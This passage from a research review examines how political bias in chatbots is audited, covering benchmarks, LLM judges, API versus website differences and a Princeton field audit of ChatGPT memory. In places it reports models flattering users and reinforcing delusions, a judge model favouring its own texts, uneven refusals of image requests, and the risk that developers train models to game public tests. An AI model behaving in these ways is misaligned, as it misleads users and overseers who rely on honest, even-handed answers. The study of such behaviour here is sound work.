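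Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted each text into one of six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con and refusal. Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a clear default stance on a neutrally worded issue when at least half of its texts fell into the same category. Each of the eight models had one on at least 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues and took a side on 111 of those. It was reliably neutral on the ethics of abortion but reliably positive about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, although Americans disagree about those too.

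The positive and negative versions test whether a model will write what the user asks for. GPT-4o mini mostly complied on 167 issues in the positive version and 197 in the negative one, though it often added a point for the other side. The more positive its default texts on an issue were, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request (correlation of −0.65). A default stance therefore affects users who ask for the opposite view as well as those who leave the choice to the model.

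Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 of the issues, using data from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They scored each party's voters on each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favour, and scored the models' texts the same way. Scores could range from −1 to +1, and the models' scores differed on average by about 0.3 from Democrats' and 0.8 from Republicans'. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party.

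The two shares in that last finding measure different things, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds. If 80 percent of Democrats support a policy, their score is +0.6. A model that takes the majority Democratic position in every text scores +1, even though its position is no stronger than a typical Democrat's. The finding is better evidence of the lean's direction than of its extremity. The 20 issues are ones on which a volunteer website had data, and they may not represent American politics.

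### The Swedish election of 2026

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to Sweden's parliamentary election. The researchers took 97 policy statements from three voting-advice applications, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 of the *IssueBench* templates in three versions. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3, each received all 24,717 prompts in Swedish, for 148,302 responses in total. About 1.3 percent were blank, mostly from DeepSeek.

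They scored each text from +2 (only pro) to −2 (only con) and averaged over the templates. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and refused three times. Its position is

$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46$$

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more conservative than the others on migration and crime. OpenAI's model stood out by producing mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

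No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals under the neutral prompts, probably because the wording of these prompts already called for the case in favour. Bruinsma and colleagues' example is a request for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, whereas the *IssueBench* equivalent would only name the euro as the subject. The results on gender also suggest that the models largely argued for whatever proposal they were given. The five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions.

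All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The parties' positions are all −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The models' distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall in the same range. These distances are therefore weak evidence that the models are close to any party, or that the left lean in American studies disappears in Sweden.

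### Role play under pressure

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) replaces single requests with 20 scenarios on subjects such as a minimum wage rise or surveillance cameras. Each has four stages, in which the model is prompted to react to a conflict, weigh its loyalties, state what it won't compromise on before a deadline, and reflect on what it gave up. Three LLM judges rate every response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five counted as left-wing and five as right-wing. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

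The eight models' commitment to a position rose from 3.1 out of 5 for a direct question to an average of 4.5 during the role play, but no model's political score moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. Unlike the experiments in which a user argues for a side and the model gives way, these scenarios push the model to choose without consistently pushing it in one direction. They show that pressure to take a stand does not move a model's politics much, but they don't test its resistance to persuasion.

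Seven of the eight models scored on the left and Grok scored on the right. The size of the lean is uncertain because the paper gives Grok's overall score as −22.7, −17.8 and −7.8 in different places, and Gemini's as 14.2 and 28.4. The judges also gave a deliberately balanced response an average of +15.5, which Khetan and Khetan interpret as a sign that the judges placed the centre left of zero.

The scoring formula could produce that result without any political lean in the judges. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as a left-wing trait with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one with a weight of 1. Suppose a careful, balanced answer gets 18 for nuance, 2 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. After subtracting the midpoint of 10, its total is

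$$0.875 \times 8 + (-1) \times (-8) = +15$$

So an answer can score as left-wing just for presenting both sides. The chatbots often hedge, which probably accounts for part of the lean that *PoliticsBench* reports.

### Essays and images from ChatGPT

Another way to score free text is to compare a model's default answer with the left-wing and right-wing versions it writes. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, asked GPT-4 for short opinion essays on 19 themes from a Pew quiz. For each theme, it wrote 20 essays each from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. A language model trained to recognize whether one text supports the meaning of another then compared every general essay with every partisan one. The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing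 essays on four, including US military supremacy. The other two themes were ties.

Motoki and colleagues repeated the comparison with images. ChatGPT used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make one picture of each theme from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. GPT-4 then rated how similar the general picture was to each of the other two, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The left-wing picture scored 24 points higher than the right-wing one on average. When GPT-4 and Google's Gemini instead compared the written descriptions behind the pictures, the gaps were 27 and 26 points, respectively. ChatGPT refused to make some of the right-wing pictures but none of the left-wing ones, so they asked for a "moderate right-wing" view in those cases.

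Gemini's agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from GPT-4's judgment of its own work. But one picture per perspective is a very small sample for any single theme, and pictures can be similar in ways that aren't political. For government services, the general and left-wing pictures were both colourful and cheerful, while the right-wing one was sombre and in black and white, so a judge could match the first two on mood alone. The method also depends on how well the model imitates each side. If its right-wing version is a caricature, even a centrist default will look closer to the left.

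### Ten thousand American raters

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 ratings, or 18 each, by comparing anonymous answers head to head.

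On 18 of the 30 questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the answers of models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those from seven. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's, despite the company's claims of neutrality. On average, they saw the models from Google and DeepSeek as close to neutral.

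The most persuasive evidence is that Democrats also saw a left slant. The Republicans' ratings alone would most simply be explained by people perceiving anything to their left as biased, but by the same logic Democrats would have seen a slant to the right.

The study also included an experiment in which some models were instructed to answer neutrally. Raters saw these answers as less slanted and trusted them more, and the lab reports that the effect was strongest among Republicans. The neutral answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty also gave strong arguments for both sides, so the change went beyond tone in at least that case. But perceptions alone cannot show how much of the improvement comes from fairer content rather than more cautious phrasing.

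### How far to trust an LLM judge

Surveys on this scale are too expensive to repeat for every new model, as Hall acknowledges, so most free-text audits rely on LLM judges. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of a sample of pairs. This sounds better than it is, because judges who pass nearly everything will agree by chance most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

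$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each pass 90 percent of pairs at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of them. An observed agreement of 92 percent then gives a kappa of 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Anthropic's published kappa for these judges is 0.55, which is moderate. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time. Anthropic correctly concludes that models are more consistent than people, but two models with similar training can also consistently make the same mistakes.

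The judges disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex instead of doing the task. Amayuelas and colleagues found the same leniency in a later OpenAI model. Kappas for agreement among their three judges ranged from 0.20 to 0.61. When they checked 12 disagreements between the Gemini and OpenAI judges by hand, the stricter Gemini judge had followed the instructions in 11. The third judge, Cohere's Command A, passed its own texts 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did, and seems to have applied the refusal scale in reverse.

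Judges do better when the task is to recognize a stance. Two people who labelled 500 texts for *IssueBench* disagreed on only 14. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.77 against their labels on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same. It almost never confused pro with con. The judge in the Swedish study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had not been fully checked against human coders when the study was published. POLI-SHIFT reduced the influence of any one judge by taking the median of three.

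The choice of judge can change a result substantially when the behaviour is rare or subtle. In a test of sycophancy on mathematical and medical questions, *FIGS* (2026) compared two judges on the same 400 exchanges with the same instructions. GPT-4o flagged 93 exchanges and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, with only 29 flagged by both.

A judge's own politics cause a further problem for paired prompts. Suppose the judge overrates left-wing arguments by an amount *b*, and write *q* for the true quality of an answer. The judge sees the pair as equal when

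$$q_{\text{left}} + b = q_{\text{right}}$$

It therefore passes a model whose right-wing essays are better by *b* and may fail one whose essays are equally good. If the model and the judge come from the same company, they may well share *b*. The model then writes two essays that it would rate as equal, and the judge rates them as equal too. High agreement among LLM judges cannot rule out a shared bias, but ratings by people from both parties could. Hall says that AI cannot yet predict users' perceptions accurately, which is another reason to keep some human raters.

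### Balance when the facts favour one side

Equal treatment is not always the right goal. Of the 212 issues in *IssueBench*, 25 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Röttger and colleagues consider a consistently negative stance on these desirable. When the Post asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and this was scored as balance.

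Factual disputes are harder to handle. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so someone has to decide which issues meet these conditions. Anthropic's grading instructions reward strong evidence on both sides, but if the evidence mostly supports one side, a model that represents it accurately will write a stronger essay for that side and fail the pair. To pass, it would have to weaken the better case or exaggerate the worse one. Climate change was one of the three topics on which Amayuelas and colleagues found the most uneven pairs, and their scores cannot separate the effect of the evidence from that of bias.

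Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly avoided the problem by choosing topics such as the death penalty, where people can accept the same facts but disagree about values. Hall expects that when the facts are clear, users may see a plain statement of them as bias, and he plans to test this. For disputes about values, auditors could compare how well the model argues each side. For factual questions, they could check whether the answer is correct under both slants, as Kim and colleagues did with questions from law and medicine.

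## Audits of chatbots in real users' accounts

Most audits of political bias query models through an API, and AI companies often object that the results don't describe their products. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate and not hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Meta had made a similar objection to a test of its Llama 2 model in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The objection is self-serving, but researchers have tested it and found it partly valid.

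### What a chatbot adds to the model

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the model receives the company's hidden system prompt before the question. It may also receive web search results and information retained from the user's earlier conversations. Even with memory turned off, models can often see the user's full name, general location and usage data, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). An auditor's query through the API usually includes none of this information.

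ChatGPT can store facts about a user as saved memories and draw directly on past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that combines such material so that each conversation starts from shared context. A user who has never said which party they support may still have told ChatGPT about a union job, a church or a gun collection.

Web search also works differently in the chatbot and through the API. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared their answers to the same prompts with search switched on. On a test of social bias, 46.8 percent of the chatbot's answers cited at least one source, compared with 32.2 percent through the API. On a safety test, the API cited sources more often. The chatbot and the API cited few of the same sources, even when they gave the same answer, so an API audit of which news outlets a chatbot cites could easily be wrong.

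### The same prompts by two routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison of API and website responses in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through the API and five times through the website. They sent both copies of a question within seconds of each other. They turned off memory and web search, except that they could only ask Gemini not to search.

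Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers on the websites. They were also more consistent. Repeated answers agreed 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent of the time on the websites. The average correlation between the API and website rankings of the seven systems was only 0.52. Much of the difference in rankings was among systems that were nearly tied, since the correlation was 0.11 on a test where all the scores were close together and 0.96 on one where they were far apart.

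None of the nine tests is about politics. The most relevant one measures sycophancy, using posts by people who want to know whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post has a second version that reverses the morals of the situation, and a sycophantic model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website, and one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points better. An API audit would have made both chatbots look less sycophantic than they were on the website.

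The team also tried adding copies of the system prompts that circulate online to its API queries. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average absolute gap in scores only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been out of date. The team also couldn't confirm that the website and the API used exactly the same version of each model, so differences between versions may explain part of the gap.

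The direction of the gap is hard to predict. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in longer conversations. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. From each of 14 starting points, it held a 20-turn conversation with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 by each route, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply.

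ChatGPT-4o showed bad behaviour, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, nearly twice as much through the API as on the website. On the website, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. This reversal is uncertain because each group had 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately, but the API results for ChatGPT-4o were clearly misleading.

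*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) also found gaps between API and web scores, in both directions, when it measured how far models validated a pseudo-scientific claim. Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast scored in the 70s on both in November 2025, but three months later its web score had dropped to almost zero while its API score was still 75. An auditor therefore can't use a standard correction to turn an API score into a chatbot score. Fixed questionnaires are affected too. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality tests to seven models and found lower hostility scores through the API.

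The preceding comparisons used accounts without a personal history. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 800 people pasted 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Asked which five companies the user might like, the API suggested Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in people's own accounts. But each person asked each question once, so the study can't separate the effect of a user's history from that of the website or from ordinary variation between answers.

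### The Princeton field audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton University team, designed its audit to make that separation. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, states with competitive Senate races. Participants first answered a survey about their politics, and the team never passed their responses on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded ChatGPT's answers.

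The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was whom to support for the Senate in Texas, given that the user cared most about the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge read all four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. Any constant political lean in a judge cancels out when the answers are compared. The blinding may have been imperfect, because a judge could tell that an answer mentioning the user's job or family had used memory.

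The repeated answers are necessary because one answer with memory and one without would differ even if memory had no effect. Write *P*₁ and *P*₂ for the slant of the two answers with memory on, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ for the two with memory off. The memory effect is the average gap between answers from different settings minus the average gap between answers from the same setting:

$$M = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left|P_i - T_j\right| \;-\; \frac{\left|P_1 - P_2\right| + \left|T_1 - T_2\right|}{2}$$

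Suppose two answers with memory both score +1, and two without it score 0 and −1. The gaps between settings are 1, 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.5. The gaps within settings are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The effect of memory is the difference between these averages, 1.0.

This formula follows the team's diagram of the design. In its written summary, the team instead subtracts only the gap between the two memory-off answers, which would give 0.5 in the example. If memory makes answers more erratic without moving their average, the summary's formula would count much more of the extra spread as a memory effect than the diagram's.

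By the summary's measure, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations larger when only one of the two answers used memory (*p* < 0.001). That is about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. Memory had the largest effect on questions about news.

The answers also moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (*p* < 0.05), or roughly 0.08 points. This result depends less on the subtraction, because random variation is as likely to push an answer left as right and so averages out. It is still the less certain of the two results. The team calls the whole analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change.

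Some individual answers moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found such recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four if the two settings had equal numbers of answers.

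The change in slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since the team found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Princeton post as quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

In Convovo's test, an OpenAI model accessed through the API and told not to hedge named the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers. ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone when given ordinary requests for advice in real accounts, although the models may not have been identical. OpenAI's objection therefore seems fair about endorsements. The answers could still lean in subtler ways, and the Princeton results so far cover how memory changes the slant, not ChatGPT's overall slant.

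### Small shifts and large ones

A shift of 0.08 points on a seven-point scale looks tiny next to the effect of telling a model the asker's party. When Törnberg and Schimmel told models that the asker was a conservative Republican, the share of questions that the models answered more like Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points.

One possible reason is that ChatGPT often doesn't know a user's politics. The Princeton average includes all users, whether or not their past conversations were about political topics such as abortion. Turning memory off also leaves the user's name and location visible, so the comparison doesn't measure any personalization based on those.

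In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested how much the content of a memory matters. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the midterms, always with the same ten search results. Before each question, the software inserted one sentence of memory or none, for 3,000 trials in total. Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning).

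The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the sources 0.125 points to the right, about the same as replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one answer in five. The Democratic version moved them 0.035 points to the left, which was not statistically significant. Hagar also tested memories about two jobs that correlate with party, college professor and real estate broker, and a placebo memory about a houseplant. None of these had a significant effect.

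A party affiliation stated in memory can therefore influence a model, while a weak hint may do very little. Real accounts probably contain more hints than explicit statements of party, which would fit the small Princeton effect. But a real account may contain hundreds of hints, and Hagar tested hints one at a time.

The effects also vary between models. One memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54 percent of its answers, up from 24 percent. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article, so the Princeton results for ChatGPT may not apply to other chatbots.

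The three experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison of their effect sizes.

| | Törnberg and Schimmel | Hagar | Algorithms+Elections Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Six models through an API | Six models in research software | ChatGPT in users' own accounts |
| Political cue | Party stated just before the question | Party stated in a one-sentence memory | Whatever ChatGPT had retained about the user |
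| Questions | Opinions on policy and society | Facts and forecasts about the midterms | Candidates, the administration, news and voting advice |
| Answer format | Forced choice | Free text with sources | Free text |
| Outcome | Share of answers closer to Democrats' | Political balance of the first three sources | Slant as rated by two LLM judges |

The answer format alone could make a large difference, because a slight change in preference can flip a forced choice but might only affect which argument comes first in free text. The questions matter too. A candidate's voting record is the same whoever asks about it, so a chatbot has less room to accommodate the user than it does when asked whether taxes are too high. There is also no way to convert 0.10 standard deviations of judged slant into percentage points of survey answers.

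A single experiment in real accounts could separate the effects of the cue and the format by varying each independently. Each participant would ask the same questions with memory on and off, with and without a sentence stating their actual party, and in both free-text and forced-choice formats. Collecting two answers in each of these eight conditions would again let the auditor subtract ordinary variation.

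If stating a party also moved the free-text answers by only a tenth of a point, the questions and the format would explain most of the difference between the studies. If it moved them much further, the weak cue in memory would be the better explanation. It would also help to have ChatGPT guess each user's party in a separate chat at the end, to see whether the effect of memory is concentrated in accounts where the guess is right.

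### Consent, privacy and who takes part

Audits in real users' accounts require access to very private information, some of which users may not know is there. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without being asked. About 28 percent contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological insights about the user.

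Princeton's ethics board approved the study. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and the team ran software to remove sensitive information. These protections are sensible but could weaken the measurement. If participants hid sentences about their own lives, the judges may have seen less personalization than the participants did.

Other studies collect more data from participants. The University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University's *Join the study* invites people to install a browser extension that, for ten days, records their browsing and copies pages from Google, ChatGPT and Gemini. Participants give up much more privacy than in the Princeton study, but the extension can capture the questions they really ask, whereas the Princeton participants sent questions chosen by political scientists.

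The Princeton sample consists of ChatGPT users in five contested states who were willing to let researchers send questions from their accounts, and such people are unlikely to be typical users. Those with the most political or sensitive histories may have been the least willing, and memory could well have the largest effect on the answers they receive.

Dropout is another source of selection. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, only 800 finished, even though it paid 12 dollars an hour. Some didn't want to create or log into a chatbot account, and others found the chatbot too slow. The researchers also recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, which is useful for comparing groups but doesn't match the population of users.

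An audit can also change the account it studies. Questions about Senate candidates may become part of ChatGPT's memory of a participant and influence later answers, including those in the same study. Deleting the chats afterwards may not prevent this, because OpenAI warns that a separate memory created from a chat can remain after the chat is deleted. OpenAI also says it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

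## What each design costs and how well it can be repeated

Researchers who query a model through an API pay for each call, meaning one prompt and the answer to it. The number of calls is a simple product:

$$\text{calls} = \text{models} \times \text{items} \times \text{conditions} \times \text{repeats}$$

A static audit has one condition and the smallest experiment has two, so an experiment needs at least twice as many model calls for the same questions. The extra calls usually cost very little. Judges, human raters and recruited users tend to cost much more than generating the answers.

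### Counting the calls

One pass of the PCT through one model takes 1 × 62 × 1 × 1 = 62 calls. The asker experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel took 6 × 587 × 6 × 1 = 21,132. Their static audit added 9,858 calls, and repeat runs added 36,000. Two follow-ups, one on the answer the asker wanted and one with non-academic askers, added another 3,240, bringing the total to about 70,000. Anyone planning a similar study should probably allow for about three times as many calls as the main experiment needs.

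Conditions multiply quickly when several features of the prompt vary at once. Debevc and colleagues had 134,400 possible prompts for a model with a persona. Running all 62 PCT items through each prompt would take 8.3 million calls for one model and one persona. With the study's eight models, three levels of numerical precision and five personas, the total would have been just under a billion.

They used a Latin hypercube instead. Suppose a test has three languages, three wordings and three option orders, which make 27 combinations. A Latin hypercube of three prompts could combine English with wording 1 and order A, French with wording 2 and order B, and German with wording 3 and order C. Every value appears once, but because French appears only with wording 2, nobody could tell which of the two caused a difference. Real designs therefore use many more prompts and shuffle the combinations.

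With 300 prompts, each language appears about 21 times but is paired with any given instruction wording only about four times. The sample therefore measures each factor's average effect well but the effects of combinations poorly, and Debevc and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about most combinations.

### Pricing the calls, the judges and the people

*GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports an API cost of about $8.87 per million tokens for a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The table uses this rate and assumes 150 tokens for a multiple-choice question and its answer. These estimates are rough because prices differ widely between models and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

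| Audit | Calls | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One PCT pass, one model | 62 | $0.08 |
| Asker experiment, 587 items, six conditions, six models | 21,132 | $28 |
| The same study with its static audit and checks | 70,230 | $93 |
| Latin hypercube of 300 prompts, one model and persona | 18,600 | $25 |
| Full crossing of 134,400 prompts, one model and persona | 8,332,800 | $11,100 |

Models that reason before answering cost more because developers generally charge for the reasoning too. A thousand tokens of reasoning per answer would raise the cost of the asker experiment from $28 to about $216.

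Free-text answers raise the cost more than extra conditions do. If the same 21,132 prompts each used 500 tokens, including a written answer, they would cost about $94. Having three LLM judges grade every answer would add about $560, six times the cost of the answers, if each judgment used 1,000 tokens, including the answer and grading instructions. Replacing two of the judges with a second wording of each question would cost less but leave the scores dependent on one judge.

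Human work costs even more. If three people each spend two minutes checking each of 200 texts, the work takes 20 hours. That would cost $240 at $12 an hour, the rate Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid their participants, and trained coders would charge more. At the same rate, recruiting 160 chatbot users for half an hour each, about the scale of the Princeton field audit, would cost $960 before any platform fees. If each of the 180,126 ratings in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall took one minute, the raters' time alone would cost about $36,000. The budget therefore depends much less on whether the design is static or experimental than on whether it uses fixed answers or free text, and an API or real accounts.

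### Where extra calls pay

An auditor who can afford 100 calls per question could ask it 100 times in the same words or spread the calls over several wordings. With *w* wordings and *r* repeats of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{s_{\text{wording}}^2}{w} + \frac{s_{\text{repeat}}^2}{w\,r}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation between wordings or between repeats of one wording. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.2 points respectively. The standard error, the square root of the variance, then depends heavily on how the auditor divides the same 100 calls between wordings and repeats.

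| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

More repeats shrink only the second term, which is tiny after 100 calls however the auditor divides them among wordings. The error from the wording stays at 0.50 until the auditor adds a second wording. The formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of those an auditor might have used. Twenty paraphrases that all contain the same loaded phrase will give similar results, but those results will still be misleading.

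If a new wording cost nothing, one repeat of each would always be best. But somebody has to write and check each wording. If that costs *c*ᵥᵥ and a call costs *c*, the most efficient number of repeats is

$$r^{*} = \frac{s_{\text{repeat}}}{s_{\text{wording}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{w}}{c}}$$

where *c*ᵥᵥ appears as *c_w*. When a wording costs as much as 100 calls, the example gives 0.4 × 10 = 4 repeats. At least two are necessary anyway to separate random variation from the effect of wording.

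Experiments benefit from a useful cancellation. If both conditions use the same wordings, a wording that pushes every answer to the left affects both sides of the subtraction equally. What remains is the variation in the *effect* from one wording to another, with standard deviation *s_d*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{effect}) = \frac{s_{d}^2}{w} + \frac{2\,s_{\text{repeat}}^2}{w\,r}$$

If *s_d* is 0.2, then 20 wordings with five repeats in each condition give a standard error of 0.05, about half the standard error of the static score from the same wordings. The experiment uses twice as many calls as the static audit, but it can measure a shift more precisely than the static audit measures a position.

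Törnberg and Schimmel used more calls for repeats than for the experiment itself. The repeats were useful because they ruled out random sampling as an explanation, but the standard deviation between them was only 0.021 on the normalized distance scale, and the median was zero. With the same 36,000 calls, they could have tested 12 more versions of the asker cues, each on 500 questions and six models. They acknowledge that different phrasings might change the size of the shifts, but the repeats can't measure by how much.

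### Rerunning an old audit

Researchers can check a published audit by recomputing the scores from the saved answers, sending the same prompts to the same model again, or testing the conclusion with new prompts and newer models. Recomputing the scores requires only the saved answers, but sending the prompts again requires the old model, which the developer may have retired or changed.

The same API name can point to different models over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that "deepseek-chat" pointed to one version of DeepSeek's model in summer 2025. A later call to that name could reach a different version. Törnberg and Schimmel released their code and data, but some of the model names they list, such as "openai/gpt-5", have no date, so running the code again might not test the same model.

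Saved outputs can sometimes solve this problem. Dai and colleagues wanted to date an older version of the moderation filter that OpenAI offers to developers. Earlier researchers had recorded the filter's output for a set of texts in July 2024. The older version gave matching results, so Dai and colleagues could label its output with that date.

Chatbots are harder to preserve than API models. Metaxa and Engler point out that developers disclose changes to system prompts inconsistently, and that separate filters can alter a model's inputs or outputs. An auditor who sees a change may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer retrained the model, rewrote its instructions or adjusted a filter.

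Models with public weights are the easiest to retest because researchers can keep a copy. Debevc and colleagues used only such models, released their code and read the answer probabilities directly, so sampling adds no variation to their main results. But the most popular chatbots run on closed models, so the audits that are easiest to repeat often cover less widely used systems.

For closed models, the record of the original run has to be as complete as possible. The *GPF-LIVENEWS* release includes the templates and finished prompts, each model's identifier and access date, the sampling settings, the system prompt and a flag for every missing answer. If a provider's terms forbid sharing the answers, Haque and colleagues release a hash of each one, a short code computed from the text. Researchers can use a hash to confirm that a copy matches the original, but not to score the answer again.

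### Freedom to choose the cues and incentives to train for the test

Static audits usually take their questions from an existing quiz, which limits the auditor's choices, though the auditor still chooses the quiz. An experimental auditor also writes the cues, and a stronger cue generally produces a larger shift. Suppose the average effect over all reasonable cues is 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between cues. An auditor who tries ten cues and reports only the largest effect will report about 0.8 points on average.

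Preregistration prevents this kind of selection because the auditor commits to the cues and the analysis before collecting data, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did for POLI-SHIFT. But an auditor can still choose strong cues at the start. Drawing cues at random from a large pool of real users' messages would help, as would asking people from different political sides to write them.

Publishing every prompt makes an audit easier to check but also easier to train for. Haque and colleagues warn that fixed public prompts can be used in model development, so that a good score eventually reflects familiarity with the test. This risk is particularly high for the PCT because its propositions have been public for so long. A developer could train a model to answer them moderately without changing how it writes about taxes or immigration.

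A developer could also train a model to pass an experiment, for example by teaching it to ignore the published cue "As a conservative Republican". An auditor can replace that cue with a new one from the same pool, whereas replacing the questions in a standard questionnaire makes its scores hard to compare with older ones. With either design, auditors could publish half of the prompts and keep the other half secret. A much better result on the published half would be evidence that the model was trained for the test.

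*GPF-LIVENEWS* builds its prompts from fresh BBC and Reuters reports. For each report, it gives every model 294 prompts, which combine 42 identities, including "Conservative" and "Socialist", with seven requests, such as how the news affects the asker. It measures how much the answers differ across identities. When repeated answers are available, it subtracts the variation between answers to the same identity, much as the Princeton team did with memory.

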